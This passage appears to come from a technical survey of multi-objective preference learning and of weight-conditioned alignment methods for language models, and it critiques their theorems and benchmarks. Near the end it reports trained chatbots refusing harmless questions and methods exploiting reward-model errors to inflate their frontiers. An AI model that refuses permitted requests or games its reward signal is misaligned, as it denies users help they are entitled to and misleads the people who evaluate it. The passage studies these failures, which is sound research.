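Cherukuri and Lala assume that a set of weights governs the answers, that the noise is well behaved, and that the differences between options' scores point in every direction of score space. The ambiguity remains under these conditions, and they avoid it in their proofs by treating each option's scores as known and estimating only the weights, using logistic regression. But a learner given all the scores can compute the frontier without asking anyone. The comparisons then show which part of it the user prefers, much as the overall hotel ratings did for Cao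 and colleagues' learner.

The theorems are therefore about learning weights, and even there the proofs have problems. To get the weights to within ε, the proof needs the error in the average loss to be at most of order ε². The proof's own formula then gives N of order d log(1/δ)/ε⁴, which at ε = 0.1 is 100 times the number claimed. The claimed rate is the usual one for logistic regression, so a better proof may exist. The lower bound applies less widely than its statement suggests, because its proof draws pairs at random and doesn't cover a learner that chooses which pairs to show.

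Another weakness is that the method is supposed to recover the whole range of weights people use, but its accuracy condition requires only that every estimated weight be close to some true one. An estimate that contains a single person's weights meets this condition even if it misses everyone else's.

### Choices instead of comparisons

Shops and investment firms often have records of what people chose, and asking customers to compare pairs would be extra work. *Inverse multiobjective optimization* uses such records to infer the objectives behind the choices. It assumes that each person picks, with some error, the best option according to their own weights on the objectives, and that the learner observes only the choice.

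Dong and Zeng (2020), in *Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning*, developed a version in which choices arrive one at a time. The learner knows the mathematical form of the objectives but has to learn some of their parameters, θ. For each choice y, the loss l(y, θ) is the squared distance from y to the nearest point in the Pareto set implied by the current θ. The loss uses the whole set because the learner doesn't know each person's weights and so can't predict which point they will choose.

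After each choice yₜ, the learner picks the new θ that minimises

½‖θ − θₜ‖² + ηₜ l(yₜ, θ).

The first term keeps the new estimate close to the previous one, and the second moves it towards fitting the latest choice. The step size ηₜ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so later choices change the estimate less.

Regret here is the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. Dong and Zeng prove that over T rounds it is at most

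(4√2 (B + R)Dκ/λ) √T.

B, R and D limit the sizes of the possible decisions, the observed choices and the parameters, respectively. κ measures how strongly the parameters affect the objectives, and λ is the smallest curvature of any objective. The average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

The bound applies only if the learner can compute the distance to the complete Pareto set, which is usually impossible. The working algorithm replaces that set with the best decisions for a finite sample of weights, and Dong and Zeng do not have a regret bound for this version. The proof also requires strongly convex objectives and assumes that averaging two parameter values roughly averages the corresponding Pareto sets.

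A learner can have low regret without having found the true objectives. The loss penalises a predicted Pareto set for being far from people's choices but not for including decisions that nobody would make, so a set large enough to contain every observed choice has zero loss.

In the main experiment, the learner observed 1,000 simulated people each choosing a point in the plane. Each person had two quadratic objectives, with weights drawn uniformly at random, and noise moved each coordinate of the choice by up to 0.5. The learner estimated four unknown coefficients, using a sample of 41 weights. It converged quickly across 100 repetitions of the experiment, and in a randomly selected run the estimated Pareto set almost coincided with the true one. But the task was much easier because the learner was given the quadratic terms and the constraints, and because the permitted ranges for the two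 objectives' coefficients didn't overlap, which ruled out swapping the objectives.

After estimating the objectives, the learner can assign each person the weights that best explain their choice. In the experiment, the resulting distribution of weights was close to the true uniform one except near the ends. There, the constraints led people with different weights to the same decision, so the learner couldn't distinguish their weights.

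A second experiment simulated 1,000 investors who traded off risk against return when dividing their money among eight shares. The learner tried to recover the expected returns of five of the shares. Its error was 0.127 with a sample of 6 or 11 weights, 0.042 with 21 and 0.009 with 41. The number of observed choices stayed the same, so accurate estimates of the objectives depended on covering the frontier closely.

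Dong and Zeng's learner updates after every round but cannot choose its data. If the records include nobody with extreme weights, it learns little about the ends of the frontier.

### Letting people answer "incomparable"

A person who can't choose between A and D may have noticed exactly the conflict that the learner is looking for. Common practice in preference-based learning is to discard such answers. Drago and colleagues instead give people four options:

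- the first is better;
- the second is better;
- the two are equivalent;
- the two are incomparable.

People may call options incomparable because the objectives conflict or because the question is unclear, but the theory covers only conflict. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted, but also when the options were about equally attractive. Some "incomparable" answers in real data may therefore mean "equivalent".

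Their *multi-objective Bradley–Terry model* starts with the list δ of differences between two options' scores, one for each objective. It gives each answer a strength:

| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| first is better | half the sum of the differences |
| second is better | minus half the sum |
| equivalent | α |
| incomparable | γ × spread + β |

The spread is √Σⱼ(δⱼ − δ̄)², where δ̄ is the average difference. It is large when one option is far ahead on one objective and behind on another. α and β describe how readily the person says "equivalent" or "incomparable", and γ measures their sensitivity to conflict. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its strength divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

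If we measure score differences in units of 0.2, as in the first example, and set α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.6, the model predicts these answers.

| Pair | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 4% | 7% | 8% | 81% |
| B and C | 23% | 14% | 29% | 34% |
| B and E | 43% | 6% | 26% | 24% |
| two identical replies | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |

The model captures both the large conflict between A and D and B's dominance over E. B and C also conflict, but the differences are so small that no answer stands out.

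The spread is an imperfect measure of conflict, because it also rises when one option leads on every objective by very uneven amounts. With two or three objectives, some values of γ make "incomparable" the most likely answer for every extreme conflict while keeping it less likely than a clear preference when one option dominates. With four or more objectives, no value of γ does both.

### Why the likelihood has several valleys

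The learner fits such a model by finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. To do this, it minimises the *negative log-likelihood*, which is the sum of −log(probability) over all the answers. If this function is convex, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill reaches the best fit. For the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the function is convex when utilities are linear in known features.

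Drago and colleagues prove that no reasonable four-answer model has this property when there are two or more objectives. They call a model reasonable if its most likely answer is a preference when one option is extremely far ahead on every objective, "equivalent" when the scores are equal, and "incomparable" when each option is extremely far ahead on some objective.

To see why, suppose the first option leads on helpfulness by x and trails on harmlessness by x, and let x run from very negative to very positive. At both ends, "incomparable" must be the most likely of the four answers, so −log of its probability must stay below log 4. A convex curve that stays bounded in both directions is flat, so people would have to say "incomparable" just as often for two identical options as for an extreme conflict. No convex curves for the other answers would then allow "equivalent" to be more likely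 than "incomparable" in the middle and less likely at both ends.

In the numerical example, −log(probability of "incomparable") is 1.54 for identical replies and falls to 0.05 when x is either 5 or −5. The curve has a hump between two low ends because "incomparable" shows that the objectives conflict but not which option is better on which objective. The learner has to pick a direction for each such pair. If it picks the wrong direction for some of them, small changes to the scores may not correct the mistake, and it can get stuck at a *local optimum*.

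For the global optimum, the bound on the error shrinks as 1/√N with the number of comparisons N. The error is the KL divergence between the true and learned probabilities of the answers. For a local optimum, the bound has a second term,

order γRΛ√(dk) × P(incomparable),

where R and Λ limit the sizes of the parameters and feature differences, k is the number of features, and P(incomparable) is the overall share of such answers. This term doesn't depend on N, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't remove it. It is an upper limit, though, and a particular local optimum may be much better than the limit suggests.

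The designer could reduce this term by showing fewer conflicting pairs, but those pairs supply the evidence about the trade-off. With two objectives, the learner can instead go through the possible directions of conflict, solve a convex problem for each consistent combination, and keep the best result. For a fixed number of features, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with N. Nobody has an equally efficient method for three objectives.

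### What the four answers can identify

Even with unlimited data and the best fit, the learner may not recover the scores on each objective. The model uses only the sum of the score differences and their spread, so any two tables of scores with the same sums and spreads predict the same answers.

Drago and colleagues' identifiability theorem describes all such tables. It assumes that the options' scores are linear functions of known features and that the pairs vary enough, which takes at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct feature differences for k features. The total over all objectives is always identifiable. The rest depends on the number of objectives:

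- With two objectives, the learner recovers the conflict up to an unknown scale, but can't tell which objective is which.
- With three or more, it can also rotate the conflict in infinitely many ways without changing any answer.

The scale of the conflicts is unknown because a person who is very sensitive to small conflicts gives the same answers as someone less sensitive who faces larger ones. The learner therefore has to assume a value for the sensitivity, γ. If it assumes ten times the true value, its estimate of each reply's conflict will be a tenth of the true size.

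| Reply | True scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.90, 0.20) | (0.585, 0.515) |
| B | (0.70, 0.50) | (0.610, 0.590) |
| C | (0.50, 0.60) | (0.545, 0.555) |
| D | (0.30, 0.90) | (0.570, 0.630) |
| E | (0.40, 0.40) | (0.400, 0.400) |

In the learned table, B dominates A and C, so only B and D remain undominated. Both belong to the true frontier, but the table leaves out A, the best reply for a user who cares mostly about helpfulness. Assuming too small a value of γ causes the opposite error. If the assumed value is less than a third of the true one, the learned table exaggerates the conflict so much that E looks undominated. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend overestimating γ, which loses some good options but doesn't admit bad ones.

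Rotation is a more serious problem because it can create or remove dominance. Suppose option X differs from option Y by (0.5, 0.05, 0.05) on three objectives, so X dominates Y. Rotating the conflict by half a turn gives (−0.1, 0.35, 0.35). The sum is still 0.6 and the spread is the same, but X is now worse than Y on the first objective and no longer dominates it. The four answers can't distinguish these cases, however many people give them.

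The theorem on the frontier concerns policies that maximise a weighted sum of the learned scores. If the learner doesn't underestimate γ, it gives the following guarantees, leaving aside ties when a weight is zero:

- With two objectives, every policy found this way is Pareto optimal for the true scores. If the assumed γ is too high, however, the search covers only true weights close to equal. In the example, it covers helpfulness weights from 0.45 to 0.55, which select B and D but never A.
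- With three objectives, policies are Pareto optimal if the chosen weights are close enough to equal. The permitted region is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of possible weights, or about 60% of its area. For other weights, no policy can beat the chosen one on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective.
- With four or more objectives, the theorem covers only the region near equal weights. For four, this is about 30% of all possible weights.

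These guarantees apply to quality but not coverage, so the learner may miss large parts of the frontier. Drago and colleagues suspect that the learner can't identify more than a few objectives from four answers under any model.

Adding a few questions about named objectives to the easier overall question might help a great deal. With three objectives, apart from the scale, the unknown rotation is one angle and possibly a mirror image. Comparisons on helpfulness alone would rule out most angles.

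The analysis also takes the number of objectives as given. Finding the smallest number that explains a set of preferences is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

Drago and colleagues prove their guarantees for a fixed sample of comparisons, with each pair drawn independently from the same distribution. The learner doesn't choose which pair to show next, so the theory doesn't cover learning round by round. A learner could instead choose pairs that distinguish between the remaining directions of conflict, but the answers it received would no longer be an independent sample, so the proofs wouldn't apply.

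### Comparisons from groups with different values

The four-answer model describes one person who feels torn, but preferences can also conflict between groups. Suppose half the users care only about helpfulness and the other half only about harmlessness. Everyone clearly prefers either A or D, so nobody answers "incomparable", but the votes split evenly.

A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes hides this disagreement. Drago and colleagues cite a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell that such a model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons each option wins. We assume that these users compare every pair of replies equally often and make no mistakes.

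| Reply | Wins among helpfulness voters | Wins among harmlessness voters | Average wins out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model ranks B and C first, although neither is anyone's favourite. The ranking also depends on which replies people see. If the designers remove E, the other four each win half their comparisons, so they tie, even though no user's preferences have changed.

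Fitting a separate model to each group and treating each group's utility as an objective avoids this problem. In this example, the frontier is again A, B, C and D. Drago and colleagues mention work by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues that treats groups of annotators as objectives and learns a set of Pareto optimal policies.

This approach treats each group's overall judgement as one objective, so it doesn't explain why the groups disagree. They might score the replies' helpfulness and harmlessness differently, or agree on those scores but weight them differently. Dong and Zeng's method assumes the second, estimating one set of objectives for everybody and a set of weights for each person. If the groups differ only in their weights, one set of scores for a new reply is enough to predict what both will think of it, but if they disagree about the scores, the learner needs judgements from both groups.

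## Iterative frontier learning in language models

Developers adapt chatbots to people's preferences mainly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has two phases. First, people compare pairs of replies, and the developer uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives higher scores to the kinds of replies people preferred. Then the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, write the goal of the second phase as maximising the average of

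r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π is the chatbot and π₀ is the chatbot before this phase. The second term is the KL penalty described earlier, with strength β, and it limits how far the chatbot can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

People take part only in the first phase. The second phase may run for thousands of rounds, but its feedback comes from the reward model. More rounds therefore bring the chatbot closer to the highest score the reward model can give, without making the reward model more accurate.

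When there are several objectives, the developer fits a separate reward model to comparisons on each one, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Asking people about each objective separately avoids the identifiability problems that arise when they give only an overall judgement. The developer then chooses weights and trains the language model on the weighted sum of the reward models' scores.

Training a separate chatbot for every set of weights takes a lot of compute. Eleven weights from 0 to 1 take eleven runs, and ten objectives with weights in steps of 0.25 would take 715. Rewarded Soups needs fewer runs because it trains one specialist model per objective, then averages the specialists' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. However, it never trains the averaged model on the trade-off that model is meant to provide. A *weight-conditioned* model takes the weights as an extra input,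 so a single model can learn many trade-offs during training.

### Panacea

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, built an early weight-conditioned language model. Each layer of a language model contains large tables of numbers. Panacea leaves the original table W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + Σⱼ σⱼ uⱼvⱼᵀ + Σᵢ s λᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ.

Each product, such as uⱼvⱼᵀ, is a pattern built from two lists of numbers, and the factor in front of it, called a singular value, sets its strength. The first sum has eight patterns for behaviour that all trade-offs share. The second has one pattern for each objective, with a strength equal to the user's weight λᵢ times a learned scale s. Raising a weight from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore doubles the strength of that objective's pattern in every layer.

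In each training step, the developer draws random weights, inserts them into the model, and adjusts the patterns to improve the weighted sum or the Tchebycheff score. Zhong and colleagues claim that at convergence this recovers the entire Pareto frontier. The claim needs three things:

- One set of parameters can reach the best possible score for every set of weights.
- For any given weights, the model can represent every probability distribution over replies.
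- Training finds the highest possible average score over all weights.

The second condition lets a model reproduce a random choice between any two policies, so the attainable scores form a convex set and every frontier point maximises some weighted sum of the scores. The first and third conditions then imply that the trained model must be optimal for almost all weights, because otherwise its average score could be higher.

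Two of the assumptions are demanding, although Zhong and colleagues consider them easy to satisfy. The first, that a single model can be optimal for every trade-off, already contains much of the conclusion. Whether it holds is the main thing one would want to know about a model with a few adjustable patterns per layer. The third requires training to find the global maximum, which gradient training of a large network is not guaranteed to do.

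A model can also be optimal for almost all weights without recovering the whole frontier, because of the ties on flat edges described earlier. If coin tosses between the five replies count as options, a model could be optimal at every weight and still return only A, B and D, without any of the mixtures between them. Including the KL penalty in each objective removes this problem, because each set of weights then has a unique best policy.

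On BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests with human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea had a hypervolume of 840 with a Llama 2 model, compared with 519 for Rewarded Soups, but its points were less evenly spaced. When the score was accuracy at predicting human labels instead of reward, the hypervolumes were much closer, at 0.337 and 0.318. The largest relative gain was on ten chat styles, including humour and conciseness, where the hypervolumes were 0.12 and 0.01.

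Panacea also outperformed eleven models that were each trained on one set of weights. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one objective helped with the other. Even so, a shared model can beat the dedicated models only if those models did not reach their best scores or stayed closer to the starting model. Researchers often use such dedicated models to approximate the true frontier, and this result suggests that they can fall well below it.

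### Multi-Objective Online DPO

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without the reinforcement learning phase. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, extended it to several objectives and to fresh replies in every round. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats these steps for each prompt:

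1. Draw random weights and round them to one decimal place.
2. Write the names of the objectives and their weights in front of the prompt.
3. Generate two replies with the current model.
4. Score both replies with every reward model. The reward models see the original prompt without the weights.
5. Add up each reply's weighted scores and label the reply with the higher total as preferred.
6. Update the model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

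The update lowers the loss

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))),

where y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose the model writes replies B and D. At a helpfulness weight of 0.7, their totals are 0.64 and 0.48, so B is preferred. At a weight of 0.3, the totals are 0.56 and 0.72, so D is preferred. The model learns to respond to the weights in the prompt because the preferred reply changes with them.

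This works only if the model already writes varied replies. If both replies are similar to B, the weights rarely change the label. The loss also uses only which total is higher, not the size of the difference.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. Anthropic-HH contains conversations with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reddit TL;DR contains posts to summarise, with one reward for the summary's quality and another for whether the post supports it. They trained two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model and measured the rewards at eleven weight settings.

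On both datasets and at both model sizes, MO-ODPO's frontier dominated those of three of the four competing methods. The exception was ODPO Soups, which averages the parameters of specialist models trained with online DPO. It scored highest on each individual objective, but Gupta and colleagues judged its intermediate trade-offs to be worse than MO-ODPO's. They plotted the frontiers but did not report hypervolumes.

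The reported numbers come from a separate test in which another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compared 1,000 replies. MO-ODPO won only if its reply was better on one objective and at least tied on the other, and the result had to stay the same when the order of the replies was reversed. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the competing methods', with larger gains on Anthropic-HH than on TL;DR. If these are percentage points and ties were rare, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3 points with 1,000 comparisons, so the smallest lead could be due to chance.

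The results also depended on how often training used each set of weights. MO-ODPO draws them from a *Dirichlet distribution*, whose parameter α controls the spread. At α = 1 all weights are equally likely, smaller values favour the extremes, and larger ones favour the middle. On Anthropic-HH, low values produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On TL;DR, high values produced almost the same trade-off at every setting. The best values had to be found by trial, and were 1.0 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for TL;DR.

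### Letting an adversary choose the training weights

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, avoid choosing a fixed distribution. Their method, MAESTRO, puts the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and adjusts the distribution while the model trains. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw weights for eight prompts from the current Dirichlet distribution, and generate and score replies.
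2. Convert each objective's scores to smoothed ranks within this small batch, and compute the weighted totals.
3. Shift the distribution towards weights that led to low totals.
4. Draw weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution, and train the model on the weighted sum of the original rewards.

The adversary is the rule in step 3. The model's updates try to raise the average total, while this rule changes the weights to lower it. The Dirichlet distribution has one parameter αᵢ for each objective, and the rule is

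αᵢ ← αᵢ exp(−ηĝᵢ),

where ĝᵢ estimates how much the average total would rise if αᵢ increased, and η is the step size.

Suppose both parameters start at 1 and the batch has only two prompts. The first has a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and a total of 0.3, and the second has a weight of 0.2 and a total of 0.6. With η = 0.1, the helpfulness parameter rises to 1.010 and the harmlessness parameter falls to 0.990. The average helpfulness weight in the next batch is 0.505 instead of 0.5. One round changes little, but if the difference persists, training gradually moves towards helpfulness. SURF also moves its weights during training, but towards gaps between neighbouring policies.

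A low total doesn't always mean the model needs more training at those weights. A perfect model choosing among the five replies would have a total of 0.9 at either extreme but only 0.6 at equal weights, because no reply does better there, so the adversary would still favour equal weights. Comparing each total with the best attainable one would solve this, but nobody knows the best totals beforehand.

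#### What the realizability condition proves

Lee and colleagues' optimality result assumes *ε-realizability*. Let V*(w) be the highest weighted total the model could reach if it trained only for weights w. Under the assumption, a single set of parameters achieves a total within ε of V*(w) for every w. They prove that a model with these parameters is within ε of the best possible worst-case average over the adversary's distributions. For weights above zero, the model is also approximately Pareto optimal among the policies it can represent.

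The proof shows that a model that is good everywhere is also good in the worst case. Because training aims for a good worst case, the useful result would be that a model that is good in the worst case is good everywhere, but Lee and colleagues state that this does not hold in general.

The five replies show why. No model can have a total above 0.6 at equal weights. A model that returns D when the helpfulness weight is below 0.5 and B otherwise has a lowest total of 0.6, so it has the best possible worst case if the adversary can pick any single set of weights. But it never returns A, even to a user who cares only about helpfulness. It could also give that user G, the reply at (0.65, 0.45) that B dominates, without lowering its worst-case total.

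#### Results against other methods

Lee and colleagues used seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The next table shows average hypervolumes over five runs, the lowest weighted total at any tested setting, and the training time. The last two columns are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless–helpful | Hypervolume, humour–helpful | Hypervolume, summarisation | Lowest total | GPU hours |
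|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 | 0.76 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 20.12 |

Bone Soups averages specialist models, each trained on a blend of the objectives. Rewards-in-Context trains a model on replies labelled with their reward scores, so the user can then request the scores they want.

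MAESTRO has a clear lead on the two BeaverTails pairs. On summarisation it leads Bone Soups by 0.008, but the standard deviation between its own runs is 0.11, so the two are effectively tied. Its lowest total on that task was also worse than the lowest totals of three other methods. The two summarisation rewards ranked pairs of summaries the same way 44% of the time, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Because the summarisation rewards conflict much less, the adversary has little to improve.

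The best evidence for the adversary itself is a comparison with three fixed distributions on Anthropic-HH. The distribution that favoured the middle was the best of the three on the harmlessness and helpfulness pair, but the worst on the humour and helpfulness pair. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs.

The ranking of the methods is less certain. Lee and colleagues measured a lower hypervolume for Panacea than for Rewarded Soups, but Zhong and colleagues had measured a far higher one using the same dataset and a Llama 2 model of the same size. Lee and colleagues had to reimplement Panacea because they had no code that ran in their setup. They also reimplemented MO-ODPO, and its frontier collapsed. They attribute the collapse to their setup, since Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model for longer and updated all of its parameters.

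### Non-linear targets and several groups

A weighted sum can't express every goal a developer might have, such as making a chatbot's score on its weaker objective as high as possible. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) addresses such goals by combining the objectives with a non-linear function and then breaking the maximisation into a series of ordinary weighted-sum problems.

With the five replies, a series of weighted sums can reach a non-linear target. Suppose the target is to make the lower of the two average scores as high as possible. A simple scheme keeps a running average of each score and gradually shifts weight to the objective with the lower average. When the helpfulness weight is just above 0.5, the best reply is B, and harmlessness falls behind. The weight then drops below 0.5, and the best reply becomes D. Over many rounds, the scheme approaches the mixture from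 the Gini index example, three Bs for every D. A fixed weight would miss this mixture because it almost always selects a single reply.

Xiong and Singh also allow several groups of people, each with its own weights. Suppose one group gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. B and D tie at 1.20 when the two groups' totals are added, but B gives the first group 0.66 and the second 0.54, while D gives them 0.42 and 0.78. If the developer instead wants the worse-off group to do as well as possible, the best mixture is again three Bs to one D, which gives each group an average of 0.60.

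Their guarantee is sublinear regret, meaning the total shortfall from the best value of the chosen target grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall approaches zero. The guarantee covers only that target, not the frontier. With several groups, the target is a single combination of the groups' values.

A practical version of the method needs almost no further training once the developer has the best policy for each individual objective. The developer could therefore calculate many targets with little compute, though the regret guarantee doesn't establish how well these targets would cover the frontier.

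### What gradient methods are proved to reach

Language models learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small parameter changes that reduce a loss. With several objectives, a natural place to stop is a *Pareto stationary point*, from which no small change improves every objective at once. More exactly, there are weights cᵢ, non-negative and summing to one, for which the weighted gradients cancel:

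Σᵢ cᵢ ∇Lᵢ(θ) = 0,

where Lᵢ is the loss on objective i and θ stands for the parameters.

Every Pareto optimal setting satisfies this condition when the losses are smooth and the parameters are unrestricted, but settings that are far from optimal can satisfy it too. Suppose a model has one parameter x, between −1 and 1, and two scores:

- first score: x² + 0.2x
- second score: x² − 0.2x

| x | First score | Second score |
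|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

At x = 0 the slopes are 0.2 and −0.2, so they cancel with equal weights and the point is Pareto stationary. Any move smaller than 0.2 makes one of the scores worse. But both scores are better at x = 0.3 and far better at x = 1, so x = 0 is not even weakly Pareto optimal. A method that uses only the slopes can't detect this.

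#### PAMA

He and Maghsudi's method, PAMA, is a form of the min-norm method described earlier that needs less computation. The min-norm method looks for the shortest combined gradient, but comparing the full gradients takes a lot of computation because each has billions of entries. PAMA instead uses *advantages*, which measure how much better a reply scored than expected, and replaces negative advantages with zero. The best weights then have a simple formula, so the computation needed to find them depends on the number of objectives and not on the size of the model.

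If a reply's advantages are 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, PAMA puts all the weight on harmlessness. If the harmlessness advantage is −0.2 instead, PAMA sets it to zero and still gives it all the weight, so the reply produces no update. PAMA therefore doesn't push the model away from replies that are worse than expected on an objective.

He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, assuming smooth losses, a small enough learning rate and bounded rewards. They describe such a point as one where no objective can improve without another getting worse, but that is Pareto optimality, which a stationary point can lack, as the example above shows. Their formal definition is weaker, and they note that it is only a necessary condition for optimality. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. PAMA also sets the weights itself, so the user can't choose the trade-off.

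#### RACO

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user chooses a weight for each objective. The method, RACO, needs no reward models because it computes a separate DPO loss for each objective from people's recorded comparisons on that objective. In each step it computes the weighted gradient, then adds a correction to help the objective that is falling behind. It caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user chose. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the proposed correction uses 0.3 and 0.7, RACO keeps the 0.3 and reduces the 0.7 to 0.2.

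Any point that RACO converges to is stationary for the user's own weighted loss, and therefore also Pareto stationary. This is a stronger guarantee than PAMA's. In the one-parameter example, the slopes have opposite signs between −0.1 and 0.1, so the min-norm method can stop at any point in that range. With equal weights, RACO can stop there only at x = 0, and from any other point in the range it moves away towards a better setting.

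Chen and colleagues prove that after T steps, the smallest squared gradient of the weighted loss seen so far is at most

2L(θ₀) / (η(1 − c²)T),

where L(θ₀) is the starting loss, η is the step size, and c, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the correction. The bound is lowest when c is zero, which is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss. It therefore shows that the correction does no lasting harm, but not that it helps. A second theorem shows that with two objectives, limiting the correction can speed up progress compared with an unlimited one. Both results cover one fixed set of weights, so eleven trade-offs take eleven runs.

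#### ParetoM3

Tang and Lu (2026), in *ParetoM3*, go beyond stationarity. Like Roy and colleagues, they look for the Pareto optimal setting that is best by an additional preference function, but without requiring convex losses. They measure how far a setting x is from weak Pareto optimality by

u(x) = max over y of minᵢ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)),

where fᵢ is the loss on objective i. This is the largest improvement on all objectives at once that any other setting offers, so it has the same form as the Pareto gap used to measure regret. In the one-parameter example, moving from x = 0 to x = 1 improves the scores by 1.2 and 0.8, so u(0) is 0.8, even though the slopes cancel there.

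Their algorithm minimises the preference function plus ρ times u(x), where ρ is a large penalty. It updates the setting x, a rival setting y that tries to beat x on every objective, and the weights used to compare them. Tang and Lu prove that this finds an approximately stationary point of the combined problem, and that the result is also approximately weakly Pareto optimal if ρ is large enough. The number of steps is of order

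(ρ/ε)^max(4θ, 2),

where ε is the tolerance and θ is a number between 0 and 1 from their main assumption.

The assumption, a form of the *Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition*, requires that wherever the gradient of a weighted loss is very small, the loss is close to its lowest possible value. Although Tang and Lu call it local because it applies only where the gradient is small, it applies at every such point and compares the loss there with the global minimum. The one-parameter example violates it, since at x = 0 the equally weighted score has zero slope and a value of 0, while the best value is 1. The guarantee therefore assumes there are no bad stationary points, which would be the main concern when training a large network.

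| Method | Where the proof says it ends | Proven speed | Trade-offs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMA | a Pareto stationary point | none | one, not chosen by the user |
| RACO | a stationary point of the user's weighted loss | squared gradient shrinks as 1/T | one |
| ParetoM3 | near a weakly Pareto optimal point | order (ρ/ε)^max(4θ, 2) steps | one, guided by a preference function |

None of these theorems covers the whole frontier. Panacea's theorem does, but it assumes that training finds the global optimum. The gradient theorems either don't guarantee this or guarantee it by assuming a strong condition on the losses.

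### Frontiers of learned reward models

The axes of a published frontier usually show reward-model scores, often from the same models that guided training. A method can therefore improve its frontier by finding replies that people prefer or replies whose reward-model scores are too high. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this risk and added the test with Gemini because of it.

On Anthropic-HH, Lee and colleagues found that at high harmlessness weights the trained models refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness model not used in training penalised them.

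A small error in the reward model can add a false endpoint to the estimated frontier. Suppose an answer to the yogurt question truly scores 0.9 on both objectives, and a refusal scores 0.1 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, so the answer dominates the refusal. If the reward model gives the refusal 1.0 for harmlessness, the refusal joins the estimated frontier. It also gets the higher weighted total when the weight on helpfulness is below about 0.11. A user who puts nearly all the weight on harmlessness then gets a chatbot that is less helpful and no safer.

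To check their main results, Lee and colleagues rescored every method's replies with reward models that none of the methods had used. MAESTRO still had the outermost frontier on both BeaverTails and Anthropic-HH, but the frontier of Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning, apparently because it had overfit to its own reward models. Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test because refusing is usually the right response to its prompts. For the same reason, it can't be used to test whether a model refuses too many harmless requests.

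A second reward model, or a judge like Gemini, can catch the first model's errors if it doesn't make the same ones. But both learned from human text and labels, so they may share some mistakes. In the main frontier comparisons for Panacea, MO-ODPO and MAESTRO, all the scores come from models or recorded labels, not from people reading the new replies.

Human raters could test such a comparison without scoring the replies. At each of eleven weight settings, they would see two methods' replies to the same prompt and say which was more helpful and which more harmless. If one method's replies win 55% of the time, the lower bound from earlier sections implies that establishing each lead with a 5% error rate would take at least 530 answers on average, or about 11,600 for all 22 leads (two per setting). The study would also have to report results by group, since Ali and colleagues found that men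 and women rated the toxicity of the same replies differently. The study would show which of the two methods people prefer at each setting, but not how far either is from the best frontier a model could reach.
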